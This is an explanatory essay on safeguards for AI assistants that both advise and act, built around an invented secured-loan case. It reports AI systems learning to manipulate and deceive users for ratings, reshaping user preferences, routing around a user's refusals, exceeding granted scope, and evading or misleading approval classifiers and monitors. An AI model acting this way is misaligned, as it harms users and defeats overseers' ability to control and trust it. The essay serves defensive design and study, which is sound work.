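# Separating AI advice from AI action: independent second opinions, disclosure and delay

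## How an assistant can produce the consent it acts on

An AI assistant is a program, usually built on a large language model, that responds to requests in ordinary language. Early assistants only gave answers, which users had to act on themselves. Many now also fill in forms, send messages and spend money. The Capitol Forum's *An Old Fix for a New Kind of Salesman*, a commentary on AI in commerce, describes OpenAI's plan to give financial guidance based on users' income, debts and spending patterns, and features at the brokerage Robinhood that let a customer's agent trade shares and complete credit card purchases.

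The usual check on an assistant that both advises and acts is to require the user's permission before it carries out a plan. But permission protects the user only if she judges the plan independently, and an assistant that came up with the plan, chose the comparisons and worded the question has already influenced her answer. Four safeguards aim to keep the assistant from producing the consent it acts on: separate systems for advising and acting, independent review by people or other AI systems, disclosure of the assistant's own influence, and a delay before execution.

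### Ana's loan

In an invented case, Ana owes £60,000 on a car and several cards, with five years left to pay at 9% interest, and she asks her assistant how to lower her monthly costs. The assistant proposes clearing these debts with a £60,000 loan secured on her home, over 20 years at 7%. Her payments would fall from about £1,245 a month to about £465. The assistant drafts the application, asks "Shall I go ahead?", and submits it when Ana says yes.

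Every statement in this exchange could be true. The loan lowers her monthly costs, as she asked, but it also raises the total she will repay from about £75,000 to about £112,000 and lets the lender take her house if she falls behind. It would still be a sensible choice for some people in her position.

The assistant shaped Ana's answer before acting on it. It treated the monthly payment as the thing to reduce, though she may have cared more about being out of debt. It offered only the loan, leaving out cheaper insurance, a talk with her existing lenders or a free debt adviser, and it described the loan by the figure that made it look best. It then drafted the application before she had decided anything, so that agreeing took one word and refusing meant starting again, and it asked whether to proceed rather than which of several options she preferred. It could also influence what happened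 after she agreed. *When History Overrides Intent* (2026), a paper on how people and language models interact, points out that once a user has decided, the assistant's response can still determine whether the action occurs and what the resulting document does. Ana agreed to "the loan", but the fees and the income she declares are in a form that she may never have opened.

The *advisor* is the system or person that proposes or recommends a plan, and the *executor* is the one that carries it out and holds the permissions to do so. Ana's assistant is both. An *AI-originated plan* is one whose goal, options or main steps the AI system proposed first. Ana's plan qualifies because the assistant suggested the loan, although the goal was hers. Her saying yes creates *circular deference*, in which the assistant defers to her consent, her consent rests on its advice, and neither has checked the plan.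 If she then grows uneasy, pastes the assistant's summary into a second chatbot and gets the same recommendation, the two judgements look separate but are under *correlated influence*, because the same summary shaped both and the same underlying model may have too.

### What a yes is worth as evidence

Consent does two jobs. It gives authority, since the house is Ana's to borrow against and nobody else's yes would do. It is also evidence. Ana knows things about her job, her family and her nerves that are in no file, so her agreement normally indicates that the plan suits her. A ratio measures how strongly:

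P(yes | good plan) / P(yes | bad plan)

The ratio is the chance that a user agrees to a plan that suits her, divided by the chance that she agrees to one that does not. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a plan suits her after she says yes are the odds beforehand multiplied by this ratio. Suppose 30% of plans suit the user. If users accept 90% of the plans that suit them and 30% of those that don't, the ratio is 3, and a yes raises the chance that the plan is suitable from 30% to 56%. If they accept 90% of both, the ratio is 1 and the chance stays at 30%, so the executor has permission to act but no new evidence that the plan suits the user.

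*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait for a human to allow or stop it. The robot aims to benefit the human but is unsure what would do so. If the plan is equally likely to be worth +10 or −10 to her, acting at once and switching off are each worth 0 on average. Asking is worth 5 if she allows the good plan and stops the bad one. If she instead says yes with a fixed probability whatever the plan is worth, asking is also worth 0, so the robot gains nothing by it. The game also allows for human mistakes, which *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) explores further, but in both models these mistakes are noise in the human's choice and the robot does not cause them.

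*AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) reports an experiment that can be used to estimate the ratio when an AI system does cause them. Participants chose between two virtual index funds. The fees made one fund better however the market moved, but it took some work to see which. Some participants got no advice, while others talked to a chatbot secretly instructed to promote one of the funds, chosen at random.

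| | Took the fund when it was the better one | Took the fund when it was the worse one | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 63.7% | 36.3% | 1.75 |
| Chatbot promoted the fund | 87.2% | 65.6% | 1.33 |

The ratios come from dividing the published shares. If each fund is equally likely to be the better one, a person who chooses without advice has a 64% chance of being right, while a person who accepts the chatbot's suggestion has a 57% chance. People agreed far more often, but their agreement was weaker evidence that the fund was the better one. Refusals became stronger evidence. Participants rejected the chatbot's pick 2.7 times as often when it was the worse fund as when it was the better one, so an executor should take an advised user's refusal very seriously.

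There is some truth in the reply that real assistants do not promote products at random and that most of their advice is sound. *AI Financial Advice* (Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues, 2026) found that following the recommendations of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 would move people towards what economists' life-cycle theory prescribes, with wider use of diversified share funds and larger savings buffers. If nearly all of an assistant's plans are good, nearly all the plans its users approve will be good too, but only because the advice is good. Users who accept whatever it proposes will also approve its bad plans, so their consent adds no protection.

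### When the assistant can change what the user wants

A conversation can change what Ana wants, whereas the discussion so far has treated her interests as fixed and her yes as a more or less accurate reflection of them. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models this change formally. It extends the Markov decision process (MDP), the standard description of a system that learns from reward, in which the system moves between states s by taking actions a, and one fixed reward function scores each step. The extended version, the Dynamic Reward MDP, adds a variable θ for the person's "cognitive state", which covers preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function R_θ, so the same step can be worth different amounts to a person in different cognitive states. The transition rule T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) lets the system's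 action change the next θ as well as the next state.

In the paper's example, a system can either show a man called Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob rates the first exposure at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who rates each further exposure at +100. If the system's score is the sum of Bob's ratings at the time of each exposure, the total is −100 after one step, zero after two and positive from the third onwards. Over any run longer than two steps, the best policy is therefore to convert Bob and keep him converted. Nobody set conversion as a goal, but it raises the score by changing the preferences behind Bob's ratings. Similarly, an assistant that training rewards for satisfied users might do better by making Ana comfortable with debt than by finding something the original Ana would have liked. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated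 Human Preferences* (2026) calls this "preference laundering", in which the system appears to serve the user's wishes while shaping them to its own ends.

The original Bob wants the system never to show him the material, even if he would later come to like it, while the converted Bob wants the system always to show it. No policy is best for both, and the numbers alone can't determine which Bob should count, because the same numbers could describe a case where the influence looks welcome. For example, the system could be a tutor, and the unpleasant first step could be a hard book that the pupil later loves.

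Carroll and colleagues found a flaw in each of eight rules for choosing whose evaluation to use. Using the final self's evaluation leaves the system free to shape that self, while using the initial self's may hold people to views they would have outgrown. The most cautious rule allows only conduct that every reachable version of the person would rate at least as highly as the system doing nothing, and in Bob's case the only such option is doing nothing. Ana's case raises the same problem on a smaller scale. Borrowing against her house would have alarmed her on Monday morning, but after half an hour of conversation it does not. An executor that follows her latest instruction is favoring her later judgment over her earlier one.

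Even "influence" has to be defined against a baseline. The 2024 paper uses how the person would have developed if the system had taken no action. *Constructive Alignment* (2026), which proposes limits on how far and how fast a system may shift someone's preferences, also uses a baseline and says the right one depends on cultural and developmental context. For Ana, the baseline could be silence or a plain list of options, and the same advice might pass under only one of them.

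Toy models prove that such an incentive can exist, but not how often a real system would follow it. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained language models on feedback from simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive for good ratings. Even when only 2% of the simulated users were vulnerable, the models learned to pick them out and behaved properly with everyone else, which makes the manipulation hard to catch in a spot check.

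### Influence that nobody intended

Reserving safeguards for manipulation is hard because it requires establishing whether a system intended its influence. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) ascribes intent to a system when one can understand its behaviour as part of a reasoning or planning process about how that behaviour affects some objective, and distinguishes this from incidental influence. Checking the difference often requires examining the system's internal model of the world, which is not readily accessible for language models.

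Looking for manipulative language is not a dependable way to tell whether an assistant has influenced someone. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports a Google DeepMind study with 10,101 participants. The researchers gave a model a covert goal in conversations about public policy, finance and health. In one condition they told it to use manipulative techniques, and in another they told it only to pursue the goal, without deceit. They define manipulation as influence that bypasses or weakens a person's capacity to reason, whereas rational persuasion offers evidence that the person can scrutinise. How often the model used manipulative cues did not consistently predict whether people changed their beliefs or behaviour.

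An assistant can influence people in ways that nobody evidently intended. ProMarket, a publication on competition and markets, describes an experiment in which 265 people shopped for clothes on Amazon with a real budget of €15 and could keep the change. Those who relied on conversational AI tended to spend more without getting better products. One group's chatbot was instructed to steer them upmarket, but other groups used ChatGPT or Gemini without that customisation. Presumably nobody at OpenAI chose the effect that Choukhmane and colleagues found in the GPT-5.2 study, where gender labels on otherwise identical prompts accounted for a third of the gap between the share holdings recommended to men and to women.

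The assistant's advice on Ana's loan might partly reflect a lender's commission, training that rewarded agreement, or just a lot of text in which people judge loans by the monthly payment. Her yes is equally weak evidence in each case. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) concedes that current frameworks do not reliably separate helpful support from legitimate persuasion and manipulation. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) notes that a response can be accurate, balanced and unbiased and still steer the user towards a commercially favoured action. A safeguard therefore has to examine the plan and how the user came to accept it, because waiting for proof of bad intent would miss many of these cases.

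### How far AI advice moves people

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the best measurements of raw persuasive strength, from four experiments with 18,978 conversations. On British policy questions, AI systems shifted people's agreement by 4.6 percentage points more than elite debaters did. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of major international competitions and had paid time to prepare. When participants could give away part of a £1 bonus, a conversation with the AI raised donations by 21 pence over a neutral chat, compared with 7 pence for professional canvassers.

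Much of the AI's advantage seems to come from writing more. It wrote 294 words per reply, compared with the debaters' 54. When the researchers limited it to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Accuracy mattered less, because participants could hardly tell true claims from false ones. Ana would type one doubt at a time and get a paragraph of reasons back within about a second.

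These systems were instructed to persuade, so the figures show how much AI advice can sway people when that is its aim. An everyday assistant may push far less. The effect also faded from 12.9 points to 1.9 among participants whom Hackenburg and colleagues reached again five to ten months later, but that does little to help someone whose assistant filed the application on the first day.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined ordinary use in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude. Fewer than one conversation in a thousand had severe potential to distort the user's beliefs, values or actions. But some users sent messages that Claude had drafted and later regretted it, saying things such as "it wasn't me". Users also gave the conversations that the researchers flagged more thumbs-up than average, so satisfaction at the time is no better a guide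 than consent.

### Two tests for a safeguard

Any safeguard against this loop must be free of the influence that shaped the original decision, and people must keep using it. Even an honest and clever reviewer is not free of that influence if they see only the assistant's summary of Ana's finances. A careful check does nothing for Ana if she clicks through it by the third week or moves to an assistant without one.

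The tests conflict. Using a new reviewer, gathering the facts again and waiting a few days all help make a check independent, but they also take time or money from the user. Asking Ana "Are you sure?" takes only a second, but her answer will depend on everything the assistant has already told her.

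## Choosing which decisions need a safeguard

If an assistant asks the user before every action, nothing happens without her agreement, but she checks each request less carefully as they accumulate. This decline in attention, when a person is asked to approve many actions and most are harmless, is called *approval fatigue*. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), a study of software that guards AI agents, compares a guard that passes five actions a day to a human reviewer with one that passes on five hundred. A reviewer can read all five requests, but after approving three hundred routine actions, she will probably approve a harmful one too. Anything as demanding as a second opinion on Ana's loan therefore has to be reserved for a small share of what her assistant does.

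### When the assistant asks about everything

Much of the evidence comes from programming. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, edits files and runs commands on the user's computer, and by default it used to ask before doing either. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, August 2026) reports that users approve 97% of these prompts. An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gave the figure as 93%. In addition, 62% of users have at some point bypassed the checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

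People who approve 97% of commands may still be reading them, since a perfectly attentive user would approve 99% if 99 commands in 100 were harmless. Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what, and the dangerous command did not run if they approved it.

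Testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic's automatic classifier, which can replace the approval prompts, blocked 937, or 89%. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Testers blocked only six commands that the classifier allowed, so requiring approval from both would have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%.

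Anthropic tested its own product and reported the results in the post announcing it as the default for most subscribers, whom it has a commercial interest in interrupting less. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, and people might take more care with their own code. Anthropic does not say whether it randomized when the dangerous prompt appeared. If it didn't, the testers who saw it after 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest, and some of the fall from 17% to 5% would reflect that difference between testers rather than fatigue.

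The company's comparison of real sessions supports the same conclusion, but it is weaker evidence because users chose their own mode and an AI model graded the harm. Among sessions its safety system flagged in May and June, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the classifier.

Researchers outside the company have found signs of the same fatigue, though only in self-reports. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. About a third of the respondents who answered questions on permissions said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee stopped caring once the requests began to look alike, and another complained that clicking something every ten seconds defeats the point of being faster.

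Approving by default is not always negligent, since some of these practitioners do it inside a sealed-off workspace, where mistakes do little harm, and inspect the result afterwards. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats approval fatigue as a recognised weakness of current agents. It cites measurements by Anthropic in which experienced users approved automatically more often but also interrupted the agent more often.

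Even a fresh reviewer may not have the information needed to judge an action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports about agents and users' files and finds that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had let the agent act without prompts. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the user's files, which even an expert may be unable to work out from one line. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) describes a more basic problem: a reviewer may be unable to judge an action by looking at that action alone. For example, Ana's assistant could ask permission to read her payslips, check her credit score, request a valuation of her house and fill in a form. She could sensibly agree to each request and end up applying for a loan without ever having considered one.

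Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of its individual requests. Some of those rejections may only be requests for changes, and Anthropic does not report whether users reject bad plans more often than good ones. But the gap is a good reason to ask Ana once, in those words, whether she wants to borrow £60,000 against her home, rather than asking her about each document along the way.

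### The consent ratio under repeated prompts

These figures allow a rough estimate of the consent ratio, which measures how strongly a user's approval indicates a good plan. Most Claude Code prompts are for safe commands, so the 97% approval rate roughly estimates how often users approve safe ones. The testers approved 86.4% of the dangerous commands.

The 97% comes from customers doing their own work, while the 86.4% comes from paid testers with nothing to lose, who may have been more careless than customers would be. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports an experiment that allows both percentages to be calculated for the same group. In one part, 34 people without software backgrounds approved or denied each of 18 actions that an agent proposed during a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. The day's tasks required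 11 of the actions, and the other seven went beyond those tasks, for example by reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

| | Approved when good | Approved when bad | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's users and testers | 97% | 86.4% | 1.12 |
| The same, after 50 or more prompts | 97% | about 95% | 1.02 |
| Yan's participants | 94.1% | 40.3% | 2.33 |

Suppose an action is as likely to be bad as good. The user's approval raises the chance that it is good from 50% to 53% with a ratio of 1.12, and to 70% with Yan's ratio. Approval may have been stronger evidence in Yan's study because participants saw only 18 prompts, each in plain language. Their cases were also milder, and they were in a simulation where a wrong answer had no consequences for them. Neither study included an assistant that had spent half an hour arguing for the action, as Ana's had, so her approval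 may be weaker evidence than approval was in either study.

Refusals lost less of their value than approvals did. The testers refused the dangerous command about 4.5 times as often as users refuse prompts in general, so an executor should still stop when it receives a rare refusal late in a long session.

### Where review changes the outcome

Asking less often only works if the remaining checks fall where they help, and intuition is a poor guide to where that is. *Knowing When to Intervene* (Sawarni, Xing and colleagues, 2026) measured where checks help by randomising review inside the task. In the main test, an AI customer-service agent dealt with simulated shoppers who wanted to cancel, change or return orders. Each time the agent proposed to use a tool, such as looking up a customer or cancelling an order, an independent random draw decided whether the call ran directly or went to a reviewer,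 with equal probability. The reviewer, another AI model called GPT-6 Luna, could approve the call, replace it or suggest a question for the customer. The team ran each agent through 2,280 such episodes.

They define the effect of reviewing one call as

b(h) = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | H = h]

H is everything that has happened up to the call, Y(1) is the final outcome of the whole task if the reviewer checks this call, and Y(0) is the final outcome if the call runs unchecked, with later reviews still decided at random. Averaging b over all calls of one kind gives the value of reviewing that kind. Because calls are chosen for review at random, the team can attribute the difference in success between reviewed and unreviewed calls to the review, including its effects on later steps.

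Review helped an agent built on the small model GPT-5 nano, both when it read information and when it changed records. The gains were clear for identifying customers, retrieving order details, cancelling orders and changing the items in them. For catalogue searches and payment changes, the confidence intervals included zero. With an agent built on Claude Haiku 5.5, reviewing calls that read information had an average effect close to zero, but reviewing look-ups of account details did help.

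A benchmark that simulates a phone produced a similar pattern. Reviewing a single call for times and calculations raised GPT-5 nano's score by an estimated 1.8 points on average (interval −0.2 to 3.8). When that call went to the tool that builds a timestamp, the average gain was 6.9 points (interval 1.2 to 12.6).

Broad categories such as "reads" or "calculations" can therefore hide the few steps where a check is worthwhile, and those steps may look harmless. Looking up a customer changes nothing and is easy to repeat, but if the agent finds the wrong person, everything it does next is wrong. In Ana's case, the equivalent step is when the assistant reads her income.

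Sawarni and colleagues used small models. They also did not correct for the many comparisons they made, so some of the isolated gains may be due to chance. More importantly for Ana, they defined success as completing what the simulated customer had asked for. The experiment therefore shows that review can catch mistakes in carrying out a goal, but not whether it helps when the assistant proposed the plan and persuaded the user to want it.

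### Five questions, in order

A triage procedure can sort decisions before anyone gives them attention. The table shows one applied to Ana's loan and to a trivial case, in which Ana asks the assistant to tidy her calendar and it proposes moving her weekly plant-watering reminder from Monday to Tuesday.

| Question | The loan | The plant reminder |
|---|---|---|
| Did the AI raise the plan? | Yes. Ana asked only how to lower her monthly costs. | Yes. Ana asked only for a tidier calendar. |
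| Does it go beyond the original request? | Yes. She did not ask for a new debt secured on her home. | No. |
| Can it be undone? | Only by repaying or replacing a £60,000 loan. | Yes, in seconds. |
| How much is at stake? | About £37,000 in extra repayments, and possibly the house. | A plant. |
| Does it turn on her values more than on facts? | Largely. | Hardly at all. |
| What should happen | The executor holds the application until Ana has had more than a yes/no prompt. | The assistant moves the reminder and keeps a record. |

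The first question is whether the AI raised the plan, because circular deference can only arise if it did. If Ana had arrived wanting a secured loan, ordinary permission would be enough for this purpose, although a lender might still want to check for fraud or typing errors. The answer should come from her first message about the problem, because by the time of the application she may well be the one saying "let's do the loan". If the assistant suggested the loan last month, it still counts as the assistant's suggestion.

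People may welcome a step that goes beyond their request. In Yan's experiment, 30 of the 34 people who decided on every action approved an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight. But the request does not authorize such a step, so the assistant has to ask about it separately and in plain terms. Having technical permission to take a step does not mean the user has authorized it. One practitioner whom Salerno and colleagues interviewed gave an agent access to a whole workspace so that it could change one project. The agent also changed other projects, which its permissions allowed.

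Reversibility and stakes need to be weighed together, because the need for a safeguard depends on how much loss would remain after Ana noticed the problem and tried to reverse it. She can't unsend a thank-you note, but the stakes are too low for it to need review. A large transfer between her own accounts is easy to reverse if she sees it in time. A plan that the AI came up with should wait for a safeguard if it is both hard to undo and high-stakes, even if it falls within what she asked for.

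The stakes also have to be judged for the whole plan. Ten subscriptions each look trivial at £8 a month, but together they cost £960 a year. Similarly, a harmless-looking step that provides information for a high-stakes one, such as reading Ana's income for the application, has to be judged together with it.

The kind of safeguard to use depends on whether a question is about facts or values. Whether the lender can raise the 7% rate is a matter of fact, which a competent reviewer could check without knowing Ana. Whether an extra £780 a month now is worth 15 more years of debt and a risk to her home depends on what she cares about. A reviewer can make sure she has seen the trade-off, but she has to decide, preferably away from the conversation that produced the plan. Most significant decisions involve both kinds of question, and it helps to separate them before sending anything for review.

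The evidence behind these questions is uneven. Practitioners in the study by Salerno and colleagues already consider scope, fit with the task and reversibility. In that study, 67% said they were less likely to grant a request that did not match the task, and 69% said the same of requests to delete files. Asking who raised the plan has less research behind it, though Anthropic's classifier applies a similar rule, treating whatever the agent chose on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. Whoever deploys the assistant must judge where to set the thresholds, based partly on how many hours of review they can provide.

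### Who should classify the decision

The assistant is well placed to answer the questions because it has read the whole conversation and is present at every decision, but letting it decide when the safeguard applies also lets it avoid the safeguard. It could call Ana's loan "refinancing", split it into steps that each fall below the threshold, or ask leading questions until she names the loan herself and the record shows that she raised it. This needn't be deliberate, since an assistant rewarded in training for finished tasks may learn to prefer descriptions that don't trigger a hold.

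After one practitioner turned down several of an agent's requests, the agent stopped asking and carried on by another route. The practitioner could not tell whether the new route respected the refusals. Salerno and colleagues recommend letting users reject an entire approach as well as a single action. An assistant could also send so many requests that a tired user approves one without checking it properly. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* refers to work in which Google DeepMind anticipates attacks designed to induce approval fatigue or to show reviewers harmless-looking summaries.

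Users do not do much better at setting the rules themselves. In another part of Yan's experiment, 35 people chose "allow", "ask" or "never" in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. An "ask" rule feels cautious but only postpones the decision, and when the agent then asked, they approved 67% of the actions that went beyond the tasks. Overall, they blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than people who decided on every action individually. Yan added some participants to this group without random assignment, but the gap was similar without them.

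A third group in the same experiment shows that sorting decisions correctly achieves little if all that follows is another yes/no prompt. For this group, a model handled eight harmless actions itself and referred ten to the user, including all seven that went too far. Participants still approved 46% of the overreach.

A separate classifier isn't responsible for finishing the task, and its designers can keep the assistant's arguments out of its input. Anthropic did this, but its engineering post reports that the classifier still missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped. In most of the misses the company examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user said as authorising the action. Ana's yes to "Shall I go ahead?" could lead to the same mistake, because it would look like clear authorisation to any classifier that reads her messages.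 If the AI proposed the plan, the classifier should therefore judge the action by the user's original request and ignore the later agreement.

Making the classifier stricter also blocks more harmless actions. The version that missed 17% of harmful actions blocked 0.4% of harmless ones, while a more cautious filter missed 6.6% and blocked 8.5%. If those rates held for a thousand actions of which ten were harmful, the cautious filter would catch about one more harmful action and raise about 80 more false alarms, and the fatigue would return if a person had to rule on each alarm.

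Some decisions, such as borrowing against a home, are serious enough to put on a fixed list that neither the assistant nor a classifier can waive. Such a list is crude, but persuasion can't change it. It still depends on recognising which decisions belong on it. When Yan tested a model that sorts software tools by their consequences, a simulated "never" rule failed to stop 14% of the tools it should have covered.

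Who writes the list matters too. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends that nobody who benefits from approval should oversee the work, which would rule out a lender that earns money on Ana's loan. The assistant can still contribute if it is allowed to ask for more scrutiny of a decision but never for less.

The same paper suggests planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether the person overseeing it still catches them. A deployer could test a classifier similarly, using invented plans that it ought to hold. To find mistakes nobody thought to plant, the deployer could use a random draw, like the one in the tool-call experiment, to send a small share of the decisions marked as minor to full review.

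## Separating the system that advises from the system that acts

Ana's assistant both recommended the loan and submitted the application, so one safeguard is to give the two jobs to different systems. How much this helps depends on what the systems share. Even if the second system runs on its own computer, it will submit the same application if it relies on the advisor's summary and accepts Ana's approval without checking how she reached it.

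### What can be separated

Designers can separate an advisor from an executor in five respects, and each interrupts the loop at a different place.

| What the two no longer share | What this stops | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions | The advisor cannot turn Ana's yes into an application by itself. | The executor may accept the yes without question. |
| Memory and context | The advisor's flattering description of the loan does not reach the system that checks it. | Ana's own messages still carry its influence. |
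| Underlying model | A mistake peculiar to one model is less likely to pass both. | Different models can make the same mistakes. |
| Training incentives | The advisor earns no reward for getting Ana to agree or for changing what she wants. | It can still influence her by accident. |
| Owner | The company that profits from the loan does not decide whether to file it. | Both companies may profit from completed sales. |

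Permissions are the easiest to check, because an engineer can have the advisor attempt a forbidden action and see whether the attempt fails. Incentives are much harder to check, because they depend on how the developer trained the systems and on who pays the developer.

### An advisor with no power to act

Sowietzki, Holter and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Your Advisor*, had a cheap model do the work with advice from a stronger one, both from Google's Gemini family. They aimed to save money, but a safeguard would need the same separation between advising and acting.

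The executor works through a task, such as fixing a software bug. A small controller called ARIA decides whether to consult the advisor. It makes this decision before each new instruction, whenever progress stalls, and just before the executor submits its result. When consulted, the advisor reads the task and the full record of the work so far, then writes an assessment with recommended next steps. The advisor cannot run tools or submit anything. Its assessment is added to the executor's instructions, and the executor may follow, adapt or ignore it.

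On 50 software problems, the executor alone solved 18%, the stronger model alone solved 62%, and the pair solved 48% at less than half the stronger model's cost. Timing mattered a great deal, since the pair solved only 28% when a similar amount of advice came at random moments. When the model coordinating the work controlled when to call the advisor, it did so less than once every two tasks, usually late, and solved 29%. An executor left to seek a second opinion is therefore likely to do so rarely, and it is better to trigger the consultation with a separate rule.

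The executor also ignored good advice, which was the main fault in 58% of the runs that still failed under ARIA. A language model classified the failures, and people checked a sample. On a customer-service benchmark, by contrast, the executor ignored less than 7% of the advice at any stage.

This design would prevent Ana's advisor from filing an application. But the executor's freedom to ignore advice protects her only if the executor can tell bad advice from good, and Sowietzki and colleagues did not test the design with bad advice. Their advisor also never spoke to a user, so it could not have persuaded one to consent.

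### Do executors simply follow the plan?

An executor that ignores advice late in a job may still follow the plan it receives at the start. In *The Default Trap*, Li, Ning and Kong (2026) chose 160 customer-service and office tasks in which an agent could usefully look up either of two pieces of information first. They gave the agent a plan that put one piece first, a nearly identical plan that put the other first, or no plan.

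In the retail tasks, one of OpenAI's models looked up A first 91% of the time with the A-first plan and 0.3% of the time with the B-first plan. Across three task types and two models, switching the plan changed how often the models made a given choice by 67 to 99 percentage points.

With no plan, the retail agent still chose A 85% of the time. A developer who deleted the A-first plan would see almost no change and might conclude that the agent was deciding independently. Li and colleagues call this mistake the default trap. The agent's own preference was also weak, since reversing the order of the listed records in a follow-up cut its choice of A from 97% to zero. The plan completely determined the choice in either order. To find out whether an executor defers to an advisor, a tester should therefore replace the plan with an opposing one instead of just removing it.

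Checking results would not reveal this deference either. In 1,080 complete runs, supplying a plan changed success rates by −19 to +8 points, and none of the differences in the retail and airline tasks was clearly distinguishable from zero.

The study shows that an executor shouldn't count as a check merely because it is a separate system. If the advisor's plan for Ana puts applying before comparing fees, the executor will probably apply first. The study doesn't show that executors carry out harmful plans, because both look-ups were harmless. Nor does it show that they would follow a plan marked as untrusted, because the plan arrived through a channel that the model treats as instructions from the app's developer.

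### A reasoning process that cannot act

*Parallax* (Fokou, 2026) leaves the executor as little judgement as possible. The idea comes from privilege separation in computer security. OpenSSH, a program for logging in to remote computers, has one process with few rights that handles network traffic, where attacks arrive, and another that controls authentication. An attacker who takes over the first process does not gain the powers of the second.

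In Parallax, the exposed part is the language model, because it reads emails, web pages and other text that may contain hostile instructions. An action passes through the system as follows:

1. The reasoning process holds the conversation and proposes an action. It has no access to files or tools. Each time it starts, it attempts several forbidden actions, and the system refuses to run if any of them succeeds.
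2. The engine, which has the tools but not the conversation, applies fixed rules that allow or block the clear cases.
3. A pattern matcher and a small trained classifier examine most of the rest, and either can block the action.
4. Doubtful cases go to a second language model, which receives only the type of action and its contents.
5. If that model cannot decide, a person does. No answer within five minutes counts as a refusal.

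The engine also saves a copy of any local file before changing or deleting it. It calls a language model for hard cases, although Fokou describes it as unable to reason. It has no plan of its own and no information about the conversation.

To test the engine, Fokou skipped the reasoning process and fed the engine 280 harmful actions, as if an attacker had already taken control of the model. It blocked 277 of them and none of 50 legitimate actions. A stricter setting blocked all 280 but also 18 of the 50 legitimate ones. Fokou had added rules after earlier tests exposed gaps, so these figures may overstate how well the engine would handle new kinds of attack.

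Ana's application would probably get through. It is a well-formed request to a real lender, and the engine has no information about why she wants the loan. One of the three harmful actions that passed was also a web submission to a plausible address. Fokou recommends human approval for irreversible external actions, but here the human would be Ana, whom the advisor has already persuaded. The paper excludes agents that talk users into harmful actions, since Parallax "cannot interpose between the agent's text output and the user's judgment".

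Parallax offers one way for the system that advises and the system that acts to have different owners. Its open-source version runs on the user's machine, so the user can control the engine and its rules even if a company supplies the model that gives the advice.

### The approval agents in Claude Code and Codex

Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's programming agent, Codex, can send risky actions to a second AI model for approval. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) explains why OpenAI separated the roles. Developers optimise the main agent to complete tasks, so it may treat an approval step as another obstacle, whereas the reviewer only has to decide whether an action should run.

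The table draws on Anthropic's engineering post, OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation and the figures from Trębacz and colleagues.

| | Claude Code auto mode | Codex Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Actions reviewed | Shell commands, web requests and others that could do real damage | Requests to go beyond a restricted workspace, the sandbox |
| What the reviewer sees | The user's messages and the agent's tool calls | The user's messages, the agent's visible updates, relevant tool calls and results, and the exact request |
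| What it does not see | The agent's messages and the results of its tool calls | The agent's hidden reasoning |
| Overreach blocked | 83% of 52 real cases | 90.3% of synthetic cases |
| Ordinary actions allowed | 99.6% | 99.1% |
| When it stops the agent | After 3 refusals in a row or 20 in total | After 3 refusals in a row or 10 in the last 50 reviews |

The percentages come from different tests, so they do not show which reviewer is better.

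Anthropic removes the agent's messages so that the agent cannot persuade the reviewer to make a bad decision, for example by claiming the user had implicitly approved an action earlier. When its engineers put the messages and tool results back, the reviewer did worse on their tests of overreach. When the reviewer saw only tool calls, it missed even fewer harmful actions but blocked actions users had plainly asked for, so Anthropic kept the user's messages.

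OpenAI gives its reviewer more of the conversation, but runs it only when the agent asks to go beyond the sandbox. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions inside the company, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and were not reviewed. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720. After the seven refusals, the agent found a safer route in four cases and asked the user in three.

These designs separate roles and some context, but the same company owns both the agent and the reviewer. OpenAI describes its reviewer as another Codex agent with a narrower job. Trębacz and colleagues report that testers misled the reviewer into approving commands, and they warn against relying on it to stop a model that deliberately hides its intentions.

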